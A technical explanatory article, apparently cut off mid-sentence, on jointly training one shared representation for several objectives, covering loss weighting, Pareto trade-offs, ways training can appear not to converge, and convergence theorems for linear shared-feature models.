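# Training one representation for several objectives: convergence, interference, and the case of capability and safety

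## What it means to train one representation for several objectives

In multi-task learning, one model learns several tasks at once and uses some of the same internal components for all of them. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vision system that estimates how far things are from the camera and labels what every pixel shows. Both tasks depend on finding the objects in the picture, so one network can do this for both. A large language model uses a single network for a much wider range of tasks. It learns from web pages, program code, mathematics, conversations and examples of safe behaviour, and its users expect it to handle all of these well.

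The shared representation consists of the features that the model computes from its input and the parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) that compute them. Training it jointly on several objectives often works well, but training can also stall, stop at a poor solution, or leave the model performing poorly on one task. These problems are all loosely called "failure to converge", although they have different causes and need different fixes.

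### The encoder and its heads

In the classic design an encoder turns the input into a list of features, and each task has a head of its own that reads those features and produces an answer. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, write the prediction for task $t$ on an input $x$ as

$$f^t\big(g(x;\theta^{sh});\theta^t\big)$$

where $g$ is the encoder, $\theta^{sh}$ stands for its parameters, which every task uses, and $\theta^t$ for the parameters of the head, which serve task $t$ alone. Specialists call this hard parameter sharing. In the soft variant, as *CoAction* (2026) describes it, every task keeps its own parameters and the tasks influence one another through explicit links.

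One shared encoder takes less compute to train and less space to store than ten separate ones, and Yu and colleagues add that pooling the labelled data of several tasks protects against overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of a small sample. The larger advantage is that the examples of every task help to estimate the encoder, which holds nearly all the parameters and so needs most of the data (the convergence theorems quantify this gain). Each task then needs only its own head, which can be tiny. The language model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters and represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as 8,192 numbers. A linear head that computes a single score from that representation would need 8,192 weights. A small dataset may be enough to fit those weights, even though it would be far too small to fit the whole model. Sharing an encoder does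 assume that the tasks need broadly the same features.

### Losses, gradients and trade-offs

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on some set of examples. Its gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

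The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. When there are several tasks, each task $t$ has its own loss $L^t$. The losses are usually added with fixed weights $c^t$, and training takes gradient steps on the weighted sum $L = \sum_t c^t L^t$. The literature calls this scalarization.

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what the weights do. Let the input always be 1. The encoder multiplies it by a shared parameter $w$; the head of task A multiplies the result by $a$, and the head of task B multiplies it by $b$. The right answer is $+1$ for task A and $-1$ for task B, and the losses are squared errors:

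$$L_A = (aw-1)^2, \qquad L_B = (bw+1)^2$$

We first hold both heads at 1, so only $w$ changes. At $w=2$ the losses are 1 and 9, and their gradients are 2 and 6. With weights of one half each, the gradient of the total is 4, and a step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes $w$ to 1.6. The losses fall to 0.36 and 6.76, and both keep falling until $w$ reaches 1. After that, the gradients point in opposite directions (a gradient conflict), and task B can improve only if task A gets worse. The total is lowest at $w=0$, where each loss is 1.

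One solution dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. A solution that no other dominates is Pareto optimal. In the example, every $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ is Pareto optimal, and the task weights determine which one minimizes the weighted loss. A weight of $c$ on task A and $1-c$ on task B puts the minimum at $w = 2c-1$, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give $w = 0.8$, with losses of 0.04 on task A and 3.24 on task B. Whether this is better than a loss of 1 on each task depends on how much each task matters, and Sener and Koltun observe that this information is usually missing.

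The Pareto front is the set of Pareto-optimal losses, drawn as a curve with one loss on each axis. In the example, each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights, but this is not true in general. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, recall the result that a weighted sum finds solutions only on the convex part of the front. Where the front is concave, there are Pareto-optimal compromises that no fixed weights will select.

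Gradient methods look for Pareto stationarity, a weaker condition than Pareto optimality. A point is Pareto stationary if some set of non-negative weights, adding up to one, makes the tasks' gradients on the shared parameters cancel, while the gradient on each head's own parameters is zero. To first order, no small step from such a point improves every objective at once. At $w = 0.5$, with the heads still fixed, the gradients are $-1$ and $3$, and weights of 3/4 and 1/4 cancel them. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point can be far from optimal, as the toy model shows once its heads are free to move. Setting $w=1$, $a=1$, $b=-1$ brings both losses to zero, so the trade-off came entirely from the fixed heads. But every gradient also vanishes at $w=a=b=0$, so that point is Pareto stationary too, although the model has learned nothing and both losses are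 1.

Such cases cannot occur if all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one) and all the cancelling weights are positive. Under that condition, given by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a stationary point is also optimal. Neural network losses are not convex in the network's parameters, and even the toy model, with three parameters, breaks the condition.

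### How several objectives enter a language model

A language model has almost no task-specific output heads. The same output layer predicts the next token of a proof, a recipe or a refusal, and only the prompt indicates which kind of text to produce. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, about a tenth in the case of Nemotron 3 Ultra. But these models learn which parameters to use, and their designers do not reserve parts of the network for particular subjects. The objectives therefore share nearly all of the network and differ mainly in their data.

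During pretraining, the long first stage, the objectives take the form of a data mixture. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) formalizes this by drawing each training example from domain $i$ with probability $h_i$. The expected loss is then $\sum_i h_i L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss on domain $i$ and the weights are the domains' shares of the data. Choosing the mixture therefore sets the relative weight of mathematics and law, for example, even if nobody specifies it explicitly. Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixture had 19 categories, with web-crawl data making up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase and 38% in the second.

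However, raising a domain's share of the training batch both shows the model more of that domain and makes errors there count for more. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by writing out the gradient step. If domain $i$ supplies a share $m_i$ of a batch of $B$ examples, its contribution to the update is $m_i$ times its average gradient, estimated from $Bm_i$ examples. Multiplying the domain's loss by a weight $w_i$ changes the size of that contribution without changing how much of the domain's data the model sees. The equation is exact for plain gradient steps, but it is an idealisation for most large models, whose optimisers transform the gradient first.

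Sometimes the objectives have explicit weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes training the smaller model on two losses combined on the same text, with a weight of 0.9 on matching a larger model's token probabilities and 0.1 on predicting the actual next token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model on example answers, again mixes data for different objectives. Nemotron 3 Ultra had no separate loss function for safety at this stage. Its SFT data included about 135,000 safety examples, a third of them in English and the rest in six other languages, and more than a million examples each for several kinds of programming.

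Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, a score that training tries to raise. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer may earn several rewards, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) defines the objective as the expected value of their sum, with the remark that the components may improve together or trade off. In GRPO, a method that scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt, the standard recipe starts by collapsing the rewards into one number. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) writes it as

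$$r_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad A = \frac{r_{\text{sum}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{sum}})}{\text{std}(r_{\text{sum}})}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the answers to the same prompt. The advantage $A$ decides how strongly training promotes or suppresses an answer. One experiment in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) used weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for format, 0.3 for length and 0.2 for structure, so that a point of accuracy was worth five points of structure. After the addition, two answers to the same prompt with the same total receive the same treatment, whatever the total consists of.

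Reinforcement learning can also combine objectives without summing them. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained on checkable tasks and human preferences together and scored each sample with the scorer for its task. The balance between objectives then depends on the choice of prompts, much as it does in pretraining.

### Four outcomes that look like failure to converge

The loss curve of a joint training run can go flat for at least four reasons, each of which can occur in the toy model.

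A stall in training may be a plateau, a long stretch with almost no progress, after which progress resumes. Suppose we train the heads too, starting from $w=a=0.01$ and $b=-0.01$, with steps of $\eta=0.1$ on $L_A+L_B$. Both losses begin at 1.00. They are still 0.97 after ten steps, but fall to 0.04 after twenty, because the parameters have slowly grown away from the bad stationary point at zero. Someone who stopped at step ten would have wrongly concluded that the model could not learn the tasks.

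An error floor is a level of error below which a method does not go, however long it runs. With both heads fixed at 1, for example, the average of the two losses is $w^2+1$, which never falls below 1. A method that also trains the heads gets below 1.

A plot of the total loss can hide oscillation. If the heads stay fixed, the tasks are weighted equally and the learning rate is raised to 1, each step turns $w$ into $-w$, so a run that starts at 0.5 alternates between 0.5 and $-0.5$ forever. Task A's loss alternates between 0.25 and 2.25, and task B's does the opposite. Their average is always 1.25, so the plot of the total is flat. A related effect can occur in the data mixture. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports large swings in the domain weights that an automatic procedure learns from noisy losses. Such weights can fail to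 settle even when the model's own training is stable.

The last possibility is that training has converged to a point that neglects an objective. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the toy model settles at $w=0.8$, where the gradient of the total is zero and the weighted loss is 0.36. This solution is Pareto optimal, but task B has a loss of 3.24. The optimisation has succeeded, so the fault lies in the weights or in the decision to keep the heads fixed. Equal weights don't reliably prevent this, since they can also leave some tasks with poor performance, according to the same survey of multi-objective deep learning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a technically Pareto solution may be unacceptable on a critical task. This matters a good deal if task B is a safety requirement.

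Oscillation between objectives, neglect of one objective, a temporary plateau, and a floor can all look the same in the total loss. Separate loss curves for each objective show oscillation and neglect. Distinguishing a plateau from a floor requires either training for longer or a theory of why progress stopped.

Divergence, in which the loss climbs, is another problem and much easier to notice. It happened twice while NVIDIA was pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model had two auxiliary objectives for predicting tokens further ahead, each with a weight of 0.05, and both sent gradients into the output layer that the main objective used. When engineers lowered the precision used to accumulate gradients in this layer, rounding erased the small contributions. One auxiliary loss began to spike, and the main loss followed. Returning to full precision stabilized the run. NVIDIA never found the cause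 of the second divergence, which occurred at about 16 trillion tokens.

### Three things that can converge

A claim that training converged is ambiguous, because it may refer to the training loss, the features or the performance on each task.

The training loss has converged when it has stopped falling or its gradient has gone to zero. A proof that an algorithm reaches a Pareto stationary point establishes this kind of convergence, and the all-zero setting of the toy model also meets this definition.

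Recovery of the true features is a stronger notion, common in theoretical work. Theorists assume that certain hidden features generated the data and ask whether the encoder finds them. The encoder can match these features only up to changes that the heads can undo. For example, $w=1$ with $a=1$ and $w=2$ with $a=0.5$ give identical answers. A low training loss does not guarantee recovery. Suppose two measurements always agree in the training data and the correct answer depends on one of them. An encoder that reads the other one reaches zero training loss with the wrong feature, and it will fail on inputs where the two measurements differ.

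Users care about how well a model performs each task on examples outside the training set. This performance can be poor even when the features are right, if a head had too few examples to learn from. It can also be good long before the loss has settled. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, separate training from held-out performance in their definition of the problem. An inner optimisation trains the model on a given mixture, and an outer one looks for the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out data, so a theorem about the inner problem does not resolve the outer one.

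Large training runs seldom continue until convergence in any of these senses. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining ended at 20 trillion tokens because NVIDIA had shortened the schedule after the second divergence. When the company later trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to imitate several specialist models at once, it found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, while others improved more slowly, so no single stopping point was best for all of them.

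Benchmark scores may also change a good deal while the shared representation stays almost the same. *UltraBERT* (2026), which describes a text encoder, reports that performance after fine-tuning barely changed across several schedules for the data mixture. The paper suggests that each dataset's share of the mixture shifts the model's token predictions, and with them its apparent ability before fine-tuning, but has little effect on its underlying linguistic knowledge. This is a hypothesis from preliminary experiments.

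## What the convergence theorems promise and what they assume

Most proofs that joint training recovers the right features concern one simplified model, with a linear encoder and linear heads. In that model, a simple algorithm finds the true features exponentially fast, with far less data than each task would need on its own. Both results depend on conditions that large language models clearly violate, and the proof shows how it uses each condition.

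### A linear model of shared features

Every task $t$ generates its answers by the rule

$$y = F_*^{(t)}\,\Phi_*\,x + \text{noise}$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The matrix $\Phi_*$ has $r$ rows, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, and turns the input into $r$ features. All $T$ tasks use the same $\Phi_*$, but each task $t$ has its own head $F_*^{(t)}$. If the answer is a single number, the head is a row of $r$ weights. The asterisk marks the true values, while $\Phi$ and $F^{(t)}$ are what the algorithm has learned so far. Each task has $N$ examples.

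As in the toy model, the heads can undo some changes to the encoder: multiplying $\Phi_*$ by an invertible matrix $Q$ and every head by $Q^{-1}$ leaves all the answers the same. So the data can reveal only the subspace that the rows of $\Phi_*$ span, which is the set of input directions to which the features respond. Theorists therefore keep the rows of both matrices orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other) and compare the subspaces. Zhang, Toso and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Linear Representation Learning from Non-IID Non-Isotropic Data*, define the distance as

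$$\text{dist}(\Phi,\Phi_*) = \big\|\Phi\,\Phi_{*,\perp}^{\top}\big\|_2$$

where the rows of $\Phi_{*,\perp}$ span the directions that the true features ignore. The norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so the distance measures the worst leak of irrelevant input into the learned features. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when some combination of the learned features responds only to irrelevant directions. With a single feature, it is the sine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one.

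### Alternating minimization-descent

Two groups independently proposed the algorithm behind many of the guarantees. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, wanted many users to train a model together without pooling their data. Nayer and Vaswani (2021), in *Fast and Sample-Efficient Federated Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, wanted to reconstruct a large matrix from a few measurements of each column, a problem that comes up in fast MRI. Each column there plays the part of a task. The algorithm repeats three steps:

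1. Hold $\Phi$ fixed and fit every head to its own task's data by least squares.
2. Hold the heads fixed, compute the gradient for $\Phi$ on each task, average over tasks and take one gradient step.
3. Make the rows of $\Phi$ orthonormal again.

The first step takes little compute because each head has few unknowns. It also makes the analysis possible because, given $\Phi$, each head depends only on its own task's data, so errors in one task do not spread to the other heads. Nayer and Vaswani proved that the error decays exponentially under this scheme, but could not prove the same for ordinary projected gradient descent on the same problem. In a small simulation by Collins and colleagues, with ten-dimensional inputs and two features, replacing the exact fit with one or ten gradient steps on the heads slowed convergence and reduced the benefit of adding tasks.

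### Why the distance shrinks

Suppose that the answers contain no noise, that the inputs are isotropic, and that there is enough data for every average to equal its expected value. The least-squares head for the current features is then $F^{(t)} = F_*^{(t)}\Phi_*\Phi^\top$, and the gradient step gives

$$\Phi' = \Phi - \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_t F^{(t)\top}\big(F^{(t)}\Phi - F_*^{(t)}\Phi_*\big)$$

To see how much irrelevant input still leaks through, we multiply on the right by $\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top$. The true features ignore those directions, so $\Phi_*\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top = 0$ and the last term disappears:

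$$\Phi'\,\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top = (I-\eta M)\,\Phi\,\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top, \qquad M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t F^{(t)\top}F^{(t)}$$

If $\eta$ is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $M$, the factor $I-\eta M$ has norm $1-\eta\lambda_{\min}(M)$. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(M)$, measures how strongly the heads use the feature direction they use least.

Orthonormalizing the rows could in principle undo this progress, because stretching short rows back to length one would magnify the leak. That cannot happen here. The heads already fit the data as well as the current features allow, so the gradient is perpendicular to the rows of $\Phi$, and a perpendicular step never shortens them. Hence

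$$\text{dist}(\Phi_{\text{new}},\Phi_*) \le \big(1-\eta\lambda_{\min}(M)\big)\,\text{dist}(\Phi,\Phi_*)$$

Finally, $\lambda_{\min}(M)$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(M_*)\,(1-\text{dist}^2)$, where $M_*$ is the same average taken over the true heads. So the speed of convergence depends on how well the tasks cover the features and how close the current features are to the true ones.

A single feature in 50 dimensions shows the second effect. A random direction typically has a squared cosine of about 1/50 with the true one, so its distance is 0.99. With heads of size one and $\eta=1$, the distance falls slowly at first and then rapidly, to 0.96, 0.86, 0.58 and 0.17 over the next four steps. At a distance of exactly 1, every head comes out as zero, so the gradient vanishes and the algorithm never moves.

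With finitely many samples, the gradient is no longer exactly perpendicular to the rows. In *Noisy Low Rank Column-wise Sensing*, Singh and Vaswani (2024) handle this by bounding the effects of the gradient step and the orthonormalization separately. If $s$ is the learning rate times the strength of the weakest feature, the gradient step multiplies the distance by at most $1-0.7s$ and the orthonormalization by at most $1+0.6s$. The product is below $1-0.1s$, so the distance still shrinks. Noise in the answers adds a constant to the bound at every step, which leaves an error floor. Once the noise matters, the number of samples their guarantee requires to lower the floor to $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. For very small $\varepsilon$, each task could need more examples than the input has dimensions, which would be enough to learn the task without the others.

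### How much data sharing saves

Suppose answers are scalar, with $d=50$, $r=7$, $T=25$ tasks and $N=100$ examples per task. Training each task alone means estimating 50 numbers from 100 examples, so the squared error scales as $d/N = 0.5$, in units of the noise variance and ignoring constants. A shared $\Phi$ has 350 entries, but all 2,500 examples help to estimate them, so they contribute an error that scales as $dr/(NT) = 0.14$. Fitting each task's seven head weights to its own 100 examples adds $r/N = 0.07$. The total is 0.21, less than half the error of separate training.

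Doubling the number of tasks would halve the 0.14 and leave the other two figures unchanged. Seven tasks or fewer would gain nothing, since each could use a different one of the seven features. A later task gains the most because it can take $\Phi$ as given and fit seven numbers instead of 50.

*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) gives a lower bound on the data that any method needs to learn the features. The $dr/(NT)$ rate matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when the tasks cover all the features about equally, so there is little room to improve on it in that case.

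### What each assumption does in the proof

The last term of the gradient step disappears for every task at once because all the tasks share $\Phi_*$. If one task depended on a direction outside the shared subspace, its gradient would keep moving $\Phi$ toward that direction, and the distance would stop falling before it reached zero. The algorithm also requires the correct value of $r$. With too few rows, $\Phi$ cannot span the true subspace, and with too many, the extra rows have no true direction to match and can point anywhere.

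Diversity of tasks keeps $\lambda_{\min}(M_*)$ above zero. Suppose all 25 tasks use six of the seven features equally, only one task uses the seventh, just as strongly, and the cross terms between features cancel in the average. The smallest eigenvalue is then 1/25 of the largest, so near the end of training each step removes about 4% of the error in the seventh feature. Reducing that error tenfold takes about 56 steps, compared with one or two for the other features. If no task used the seventh feature, the algorithm could never find it. Collins and colleagues show an extreme version of this failure, in which all users must share one head as well as the encoder. The data then constrain only the average of the users' true heads, so training can recover at most one feature direction, however many users take part.

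Nayer and Vaswani add a related condition, incoherence, under which no single task holds most of the signal. If one task did, data from the others could not make up for a shortage of measurements on it, because each measurement concerns only one task.

Isotropy lets the derivation treat the covariance matrix of the inputs (the table of their variances and correlations) as the identity. If the inputs are even mildly anisotropic, the gradient mixes relevant directions with irrelevant ones and the cancellation fails.

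A head fitted to noisy examples also fits part of their noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the same examples then supply the gradient for $\Phi$, the errors in the head and the gradient are correlated, and averaging over more tasks does not remove the resulting bias. They therefore fit the heads on one batch and compute the gradient on another. Collins and colleagues use the same batch for both in their analysis, which is harmless because they assume noise-free answers. In ordinary training, the heads and the encoder learn from the same noisy batch at every step.

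The proofs also require a good starting representation, so that the learned heads already use every feature. Collins and colleagues require only that the starting distance be bounded away from 1. Vaswani (2023), in *Efficient Federated Low Rank Matrix Recovery via Alternating GD and Minimization*, gives a much shorter proof but requires a starting distance below $0.02/(\sqrt{r}\,\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the strongest feature to the weakest across the tasks. For seven equally strong features, this limit is about 0.008.

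The starting point comes from a separate calculation. Collins and colleagues use a version that averages $y^2xx^\top$ over all the data and takes the top $r$ eigenvectors of the result. For Gaussian inputs, this works because $y^2$ tends to be large when $x$ points along a direction that affects $y$, so the average is largest along those directions.

The need for a special starting point may be the least important assumption in practice. In simulations with 600 tasks and four features, Singh and Vaswani compared a random start with two calculated ones, and their own calculated start converged faster. But Zhang and colleagues found that a special start was often unnecessary. The one-feature example suggests why. A random start is almost never at exactly a right angle to the truth, so it only adds some extra steps.

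The linearity assumption is harder to drop. With it, the least-squares head has an explicit formula, and "the right features" can be defined as a subspace. The features of a deep network have no such subspace to compare.

### Knowing that a good solution exists, and finding it

Many theorems in this field assume that the encoder and heads with the lowest total training loss have already been found, and then bound that solution's error on new data. They do not show that training will find it. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, state that they are not concerned with the algorithm, which lets them treat very general encoders, including deep networks. With $T$ training tasks and $N$ examples per task, the error from learning the encoder typically falls as $1/\sqrt{NT}$ on the training tasks. For new tasks drawn from the same source,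 their bound has a term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ that more data per task cannot reduce. For instance, more data from the training tasks will not reveal a rare feature that matters in none of them.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, remove that term by requiring diverse tasks. A new task with $n$ examples then has an error of order $dr/(NT) + r/n$. In the linear case, the training inputs must vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs do, but they need not be isotropic. The result still assumes the best fit, and it needs $N$ to be well above $d$. Each training task then has enough data to be learned alone, and Collins and colleagues object that this removes much of the reason to learn the tasks together.

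Assuming that training finds the best fit is a strong assumption, because the loss is not convex even when everything is linear. It also has the same all-zero stationary point as the toy model. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* partly removes the need for this assumption by showing that every local minimum of a suitably regularized loss lies close to the true features, so reaching any local minimum is enough. Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation*, note that a technical condition remains, which is that the algorithm must converge to a point inside a region fixed in advance.

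### Gradient descent from a random start

Ding and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method much closer to ordinary training. The method starts from small random values and runs in two phases, updating the encoder and all the heads together by gradient descent.

The first phase uses the plain squared error and brings the parameters close to a correct solution. The second adds a penalty that keeps the encoder and the heads at similar scales. Without the penalty, one can grow while the other shrinks and their product stays the same, which slows convergence. When the features are equally strong, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the problem. Earlier analyses of plain gradient descent needed step sizes that shrink with $d$, and therefore many more steps.

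The average squared error over the tasks is of order $dr/(NT)$. Earlier guarantees for methods that minimize the training loss had an extra factor of $r$. In the example with 25 tasks, that factor raises the bound from 0.14 to 0.98, which is worse than the 0.5 for separate training, so, ignoring constants, the older bounds could not show that sharing helps.

The data must satisfy a restricted isometry property. For every task and every direction $v$, the average of $(v^\top x)^2$ over the sample must be within $\delta\|v\|^2$ of $\|v\|^2$, which means each task's sample must be nearly isotropic. Earlier analyses required $\delta$ to be of order $1/r$, but the first phase now requires only order $1/\sqrt{r}$. For Gaussian inputs, this reduces the required sample from about $dr^2$ examples per task to about $dr$.

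| | Collins and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Common linear representation, known $r$ | Required | Required |
| Inputs | Isotropic | Nearly isotropic in every task's sample |
| Coverage of features | Every group of tasks chosen for a round uses all features | Bounded ratio of strongest to weakest feature |
| Noise in the answers | None | Gaussian |
| Start | Distance bounded away from 1 | Small random values |
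| Data | Fresh batch each round | Same data throughout |
| Heads | Exact least squares | Gradient steps |
| Orthonormalization | Every round | None |
| Examples per task, without constants | $r^2d/T + r^3\log T$ per round | $dr$ in total |

The last row shows the new theorem's drawback. With $d=50$ and $r=7$, it requires about 350 examples per task, so it does not cover the example with 100. It applies where each task could already be learned alone and sharing makes the result more accurate. At 350 examples per task and 25 tasks, the error is of order 0.04, against 0.14 for separate training.

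The number of examples needed rises steeply when features differ in strength, because the theorem also requires $\delta$ to be at most of order $\kappa^{-6}$. If the strongest feature is only twice as strong as the weakest, this limit is about 1/64, and Gaussian inputs would need around 4,000 examples per input dimension. This worst-case bound probably overstates the real need by a wide margin, but it makes the guarantee informative only when the tasks use all the features about equally.

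### Nonlinear representations

The guarantees are much weaker for nonlinear encoders. Du and colleagues cover two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. They again assume that training has found the best fit. They cite a result showing that training can find it in a reasonable number of steps, but this may require a network of exponential width.

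*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, by Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), analyses an algorithm on a two-layer nonlinear network. The network learns a single task, whose answer is a nonlinear function of the input's component along one direction. Plain gradient descent is known to learn useful features in this setting when the inputs are isotropic, and the paper shows that it can fail when they are not. The paper also shows that fitting the head exactly is the same as taking a preconditioned gradient step with a learning rate of one, so exact fitting is less artificial than it looks. A smaller learning rate moves the head part of the way to the least-squares answer.

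The evidence for networks with more than two layers is experimental. Collins and colleagues trained a five-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided among 100 users. They started from random values and trained each head with many gradient steps instead of fitting it exactly. When every user had photographs from five classes, sharing an encoder raised average accuracy from the 70.7% users reached by training alone to 75.7%. When every user had only two classes, sharing lowered it from 89.8% to 87.7%, presumably because telling two classes apart is easy enough to learn from one user's data.

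An alternative method that updated the encoder and the heads simultaneously reached 73.8% and 87.1% in the two cases. Fitting the heads first, which the proofs rely on heavily, therefore improved the results by less than two percentage points.

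## Why gradient descent stalls when the data are uneven

Alternating minimization-descent finds the true features exponentially fast if the inputs are isotropic and the answers contain no noise. Real data meet neither condition, and Zhang and colleagues found that even mildly uneven inputs can leave the method far from the true features. They attribute this to two terms in the update that are absent in the ideal case.

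### Two extra terms in the update

Let $\hat\Sigma^{(t)}$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over task $t$'s batch, which is the covariance of its inputs, and let $E^{(t)}$ be the average of the noise times $x^\top$. Before orthonormalization, one step gives

$$\Phi' = \Phi - \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_t F^{(t)\top}\big(F^{(t)}\Phi - F_*^{(t)}\Phi_*\big)\hat\Sigma^{(t)} + \frac{\eta}{T}\sum_t F^{(t)\top}E^{(t)}$$

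As in the ideal-case proof, we multiply both sides by $\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top$ to see how irrelevant input leaks in. The part containing $\Phi_*$ vanishes if $\hat\Sigma^{(t)}$ is close to the identity. For other inputs, $\Phi_*\hat\Sigma^{(t)}\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top$, which measures how strongly the relevant directions correlate with the irrelevant ones, is generally not zero. The gradient for a relevant direction then also has components along the irrelevant directions that correlate with it.

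Unequal variances are enough to make the true feature covary with an irrelevant one, even if the input coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose the true feature is $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ is irrelevant. If $x_1$ has variance 4 and $x_2$ has variance 1, the covariance between the sum and the difference is $4-1=3$. In the worst case, this covariance is as large as the difference between the largest and smallest variances in any direction.

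The last term in the update contains the bias from using the same noisy examples to fit the heads and compute the gradient. Because $F^{(t)}$ and $E^{(t)}$ then contain the same noise, their product does not average to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this term stops shrinking as tasks are added, even if all the tasks are identical.

### Slow progress or an error floor

Without noise, the heads fit perfectly once $\Phi$ spans the true subspace, so $F^{(t)}\Phi = F_*^{(t)}\Phi_*$ for every task and the update is zero whatever the covariances are. Uneven inputs therefore do not move the encoder off the true subspace, though they can make it converge very slowly.

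A two-input example shows how much correlation slows gradient descent. Let both inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the target be $x_1$, and the current feature be $x_1+\varepsilon x_2$ with a small $\varepsilon$. The best head is about $1-\varepsilon\rho$, which leaves a prediction error of about $\varepsilon(x_2-\rho x_1)$. The gradient for the unwanted weight on $x_2$ is then about $\varepsilon(1-\rho^2)$, so a step multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about $1-\eta(1-\rho^2)$. At $\eta=1$, one step removes almost all of $\varepsilon$ if the inputs are uncorrelated. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold takes 11 steps at a correlation of 0.9 and about 115 at 0.99, while at a correlation of 1 $\varepsilon$ never shrinks.

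In the simplest case, the noise term doesn't produce an error floor. Suppose the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ on every example and is independent of the inputs. Fitting $r$ head weights to $N$ scalar answers then leaves, on average, the squared error of the noise-free problem plus $\sigma^2(N-r)$. The added term is the same for every $\Phi$, so its gradient is zero. The encoder's gradient, taken at the best heads, is the gradient of this remaining error, so on average it equals the noise-free gradient. The noise also disturbs the heads in the middle term of the update, and on average this effect cancels the noise term. A bound that treats the terms separately misses the cancellation and has a floor that the algorithm need not have.

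The cancellation fails if the noise is larger for some inputs than for others. It also fails for time series, where the noise at one moment changes the next input. Zhang and colleagues designed their method partly for time series, where averaging over more tasks may still leave a bias.

### Why whitening each task's inputs does not help

The obvious remedy for uneven inputs is to whiten them, that is, to transform them so that they become isotropic. If every task has the same covariance this is harmless, because the transformation can be undone at the end. But suppose each task $t$ has its own covariance $\Sigma^{(t)}$ and we replace $x$ by $v = (\Sigma^{(t)})^{-1/2}x$. The task then becomes

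$$y = F_*^{(t)}\,\Phi_*\,(\Sigma^{(t)})^{1/2}\,v + \text{noise}$$

The features to be learned are now the rows of $\Phi_*(\Sigma^{(t)})^{1/2}$, which differ from task to task. In a task where both inputs have variance 1, whitening turns the earlier feature $x_1+x_2$ into $v_1+v_2$. In a task where $x_1$ has variance 4, it becomes $2v_1+v_2$, a direction about 18 degrees away. After whitening, the two tasks therefore no longer share a single feature direction.

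### De-bias and Feature-Whiten

Zhang and colleagues correct the gradient instead of the inputs, so that $\Phi$ still applies to the original $x$. Their algorithm, De-bias and Feature-Whiten, repeats these steps:

1. Draw fresh examples for every task and split them into two separate batches.
2. Fit each head by least squares on the first batch.
3. Compute the task's gradient for $\Phi$ on the second batch.
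4. Multiply this gradient on the right by the inverse of the task's own input covariance, estimated from the second batch.
5. Average the resulting updates over tasks and make the rows of $\Phi$ orthonormal.

Applying each task's inverse covariance cancels the factor $\hat\Sigma^{(t)}$ in its update, so the argument for isotropic inputs applies again. The heads are fitted on different examples from those used for the gradient, so their errors are independent of the gradient noise, which therefore averages to zero.

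The two changes belong together because splitting the batches without whitening can create the kind of floor that splitting was meant to remove. In that case, a head with error $\delta$ contributes an average of $\delta^\top\delta\,\Phi_*\Sigma^{(t)}\Phi_{*,\perp}^\top$ to the leak at the true solution, and the squared errors do not cancel across tasks. Whitening removes the covariance from this expression, which makes the contribution zero.

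The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a chosen failure rate), one round gives

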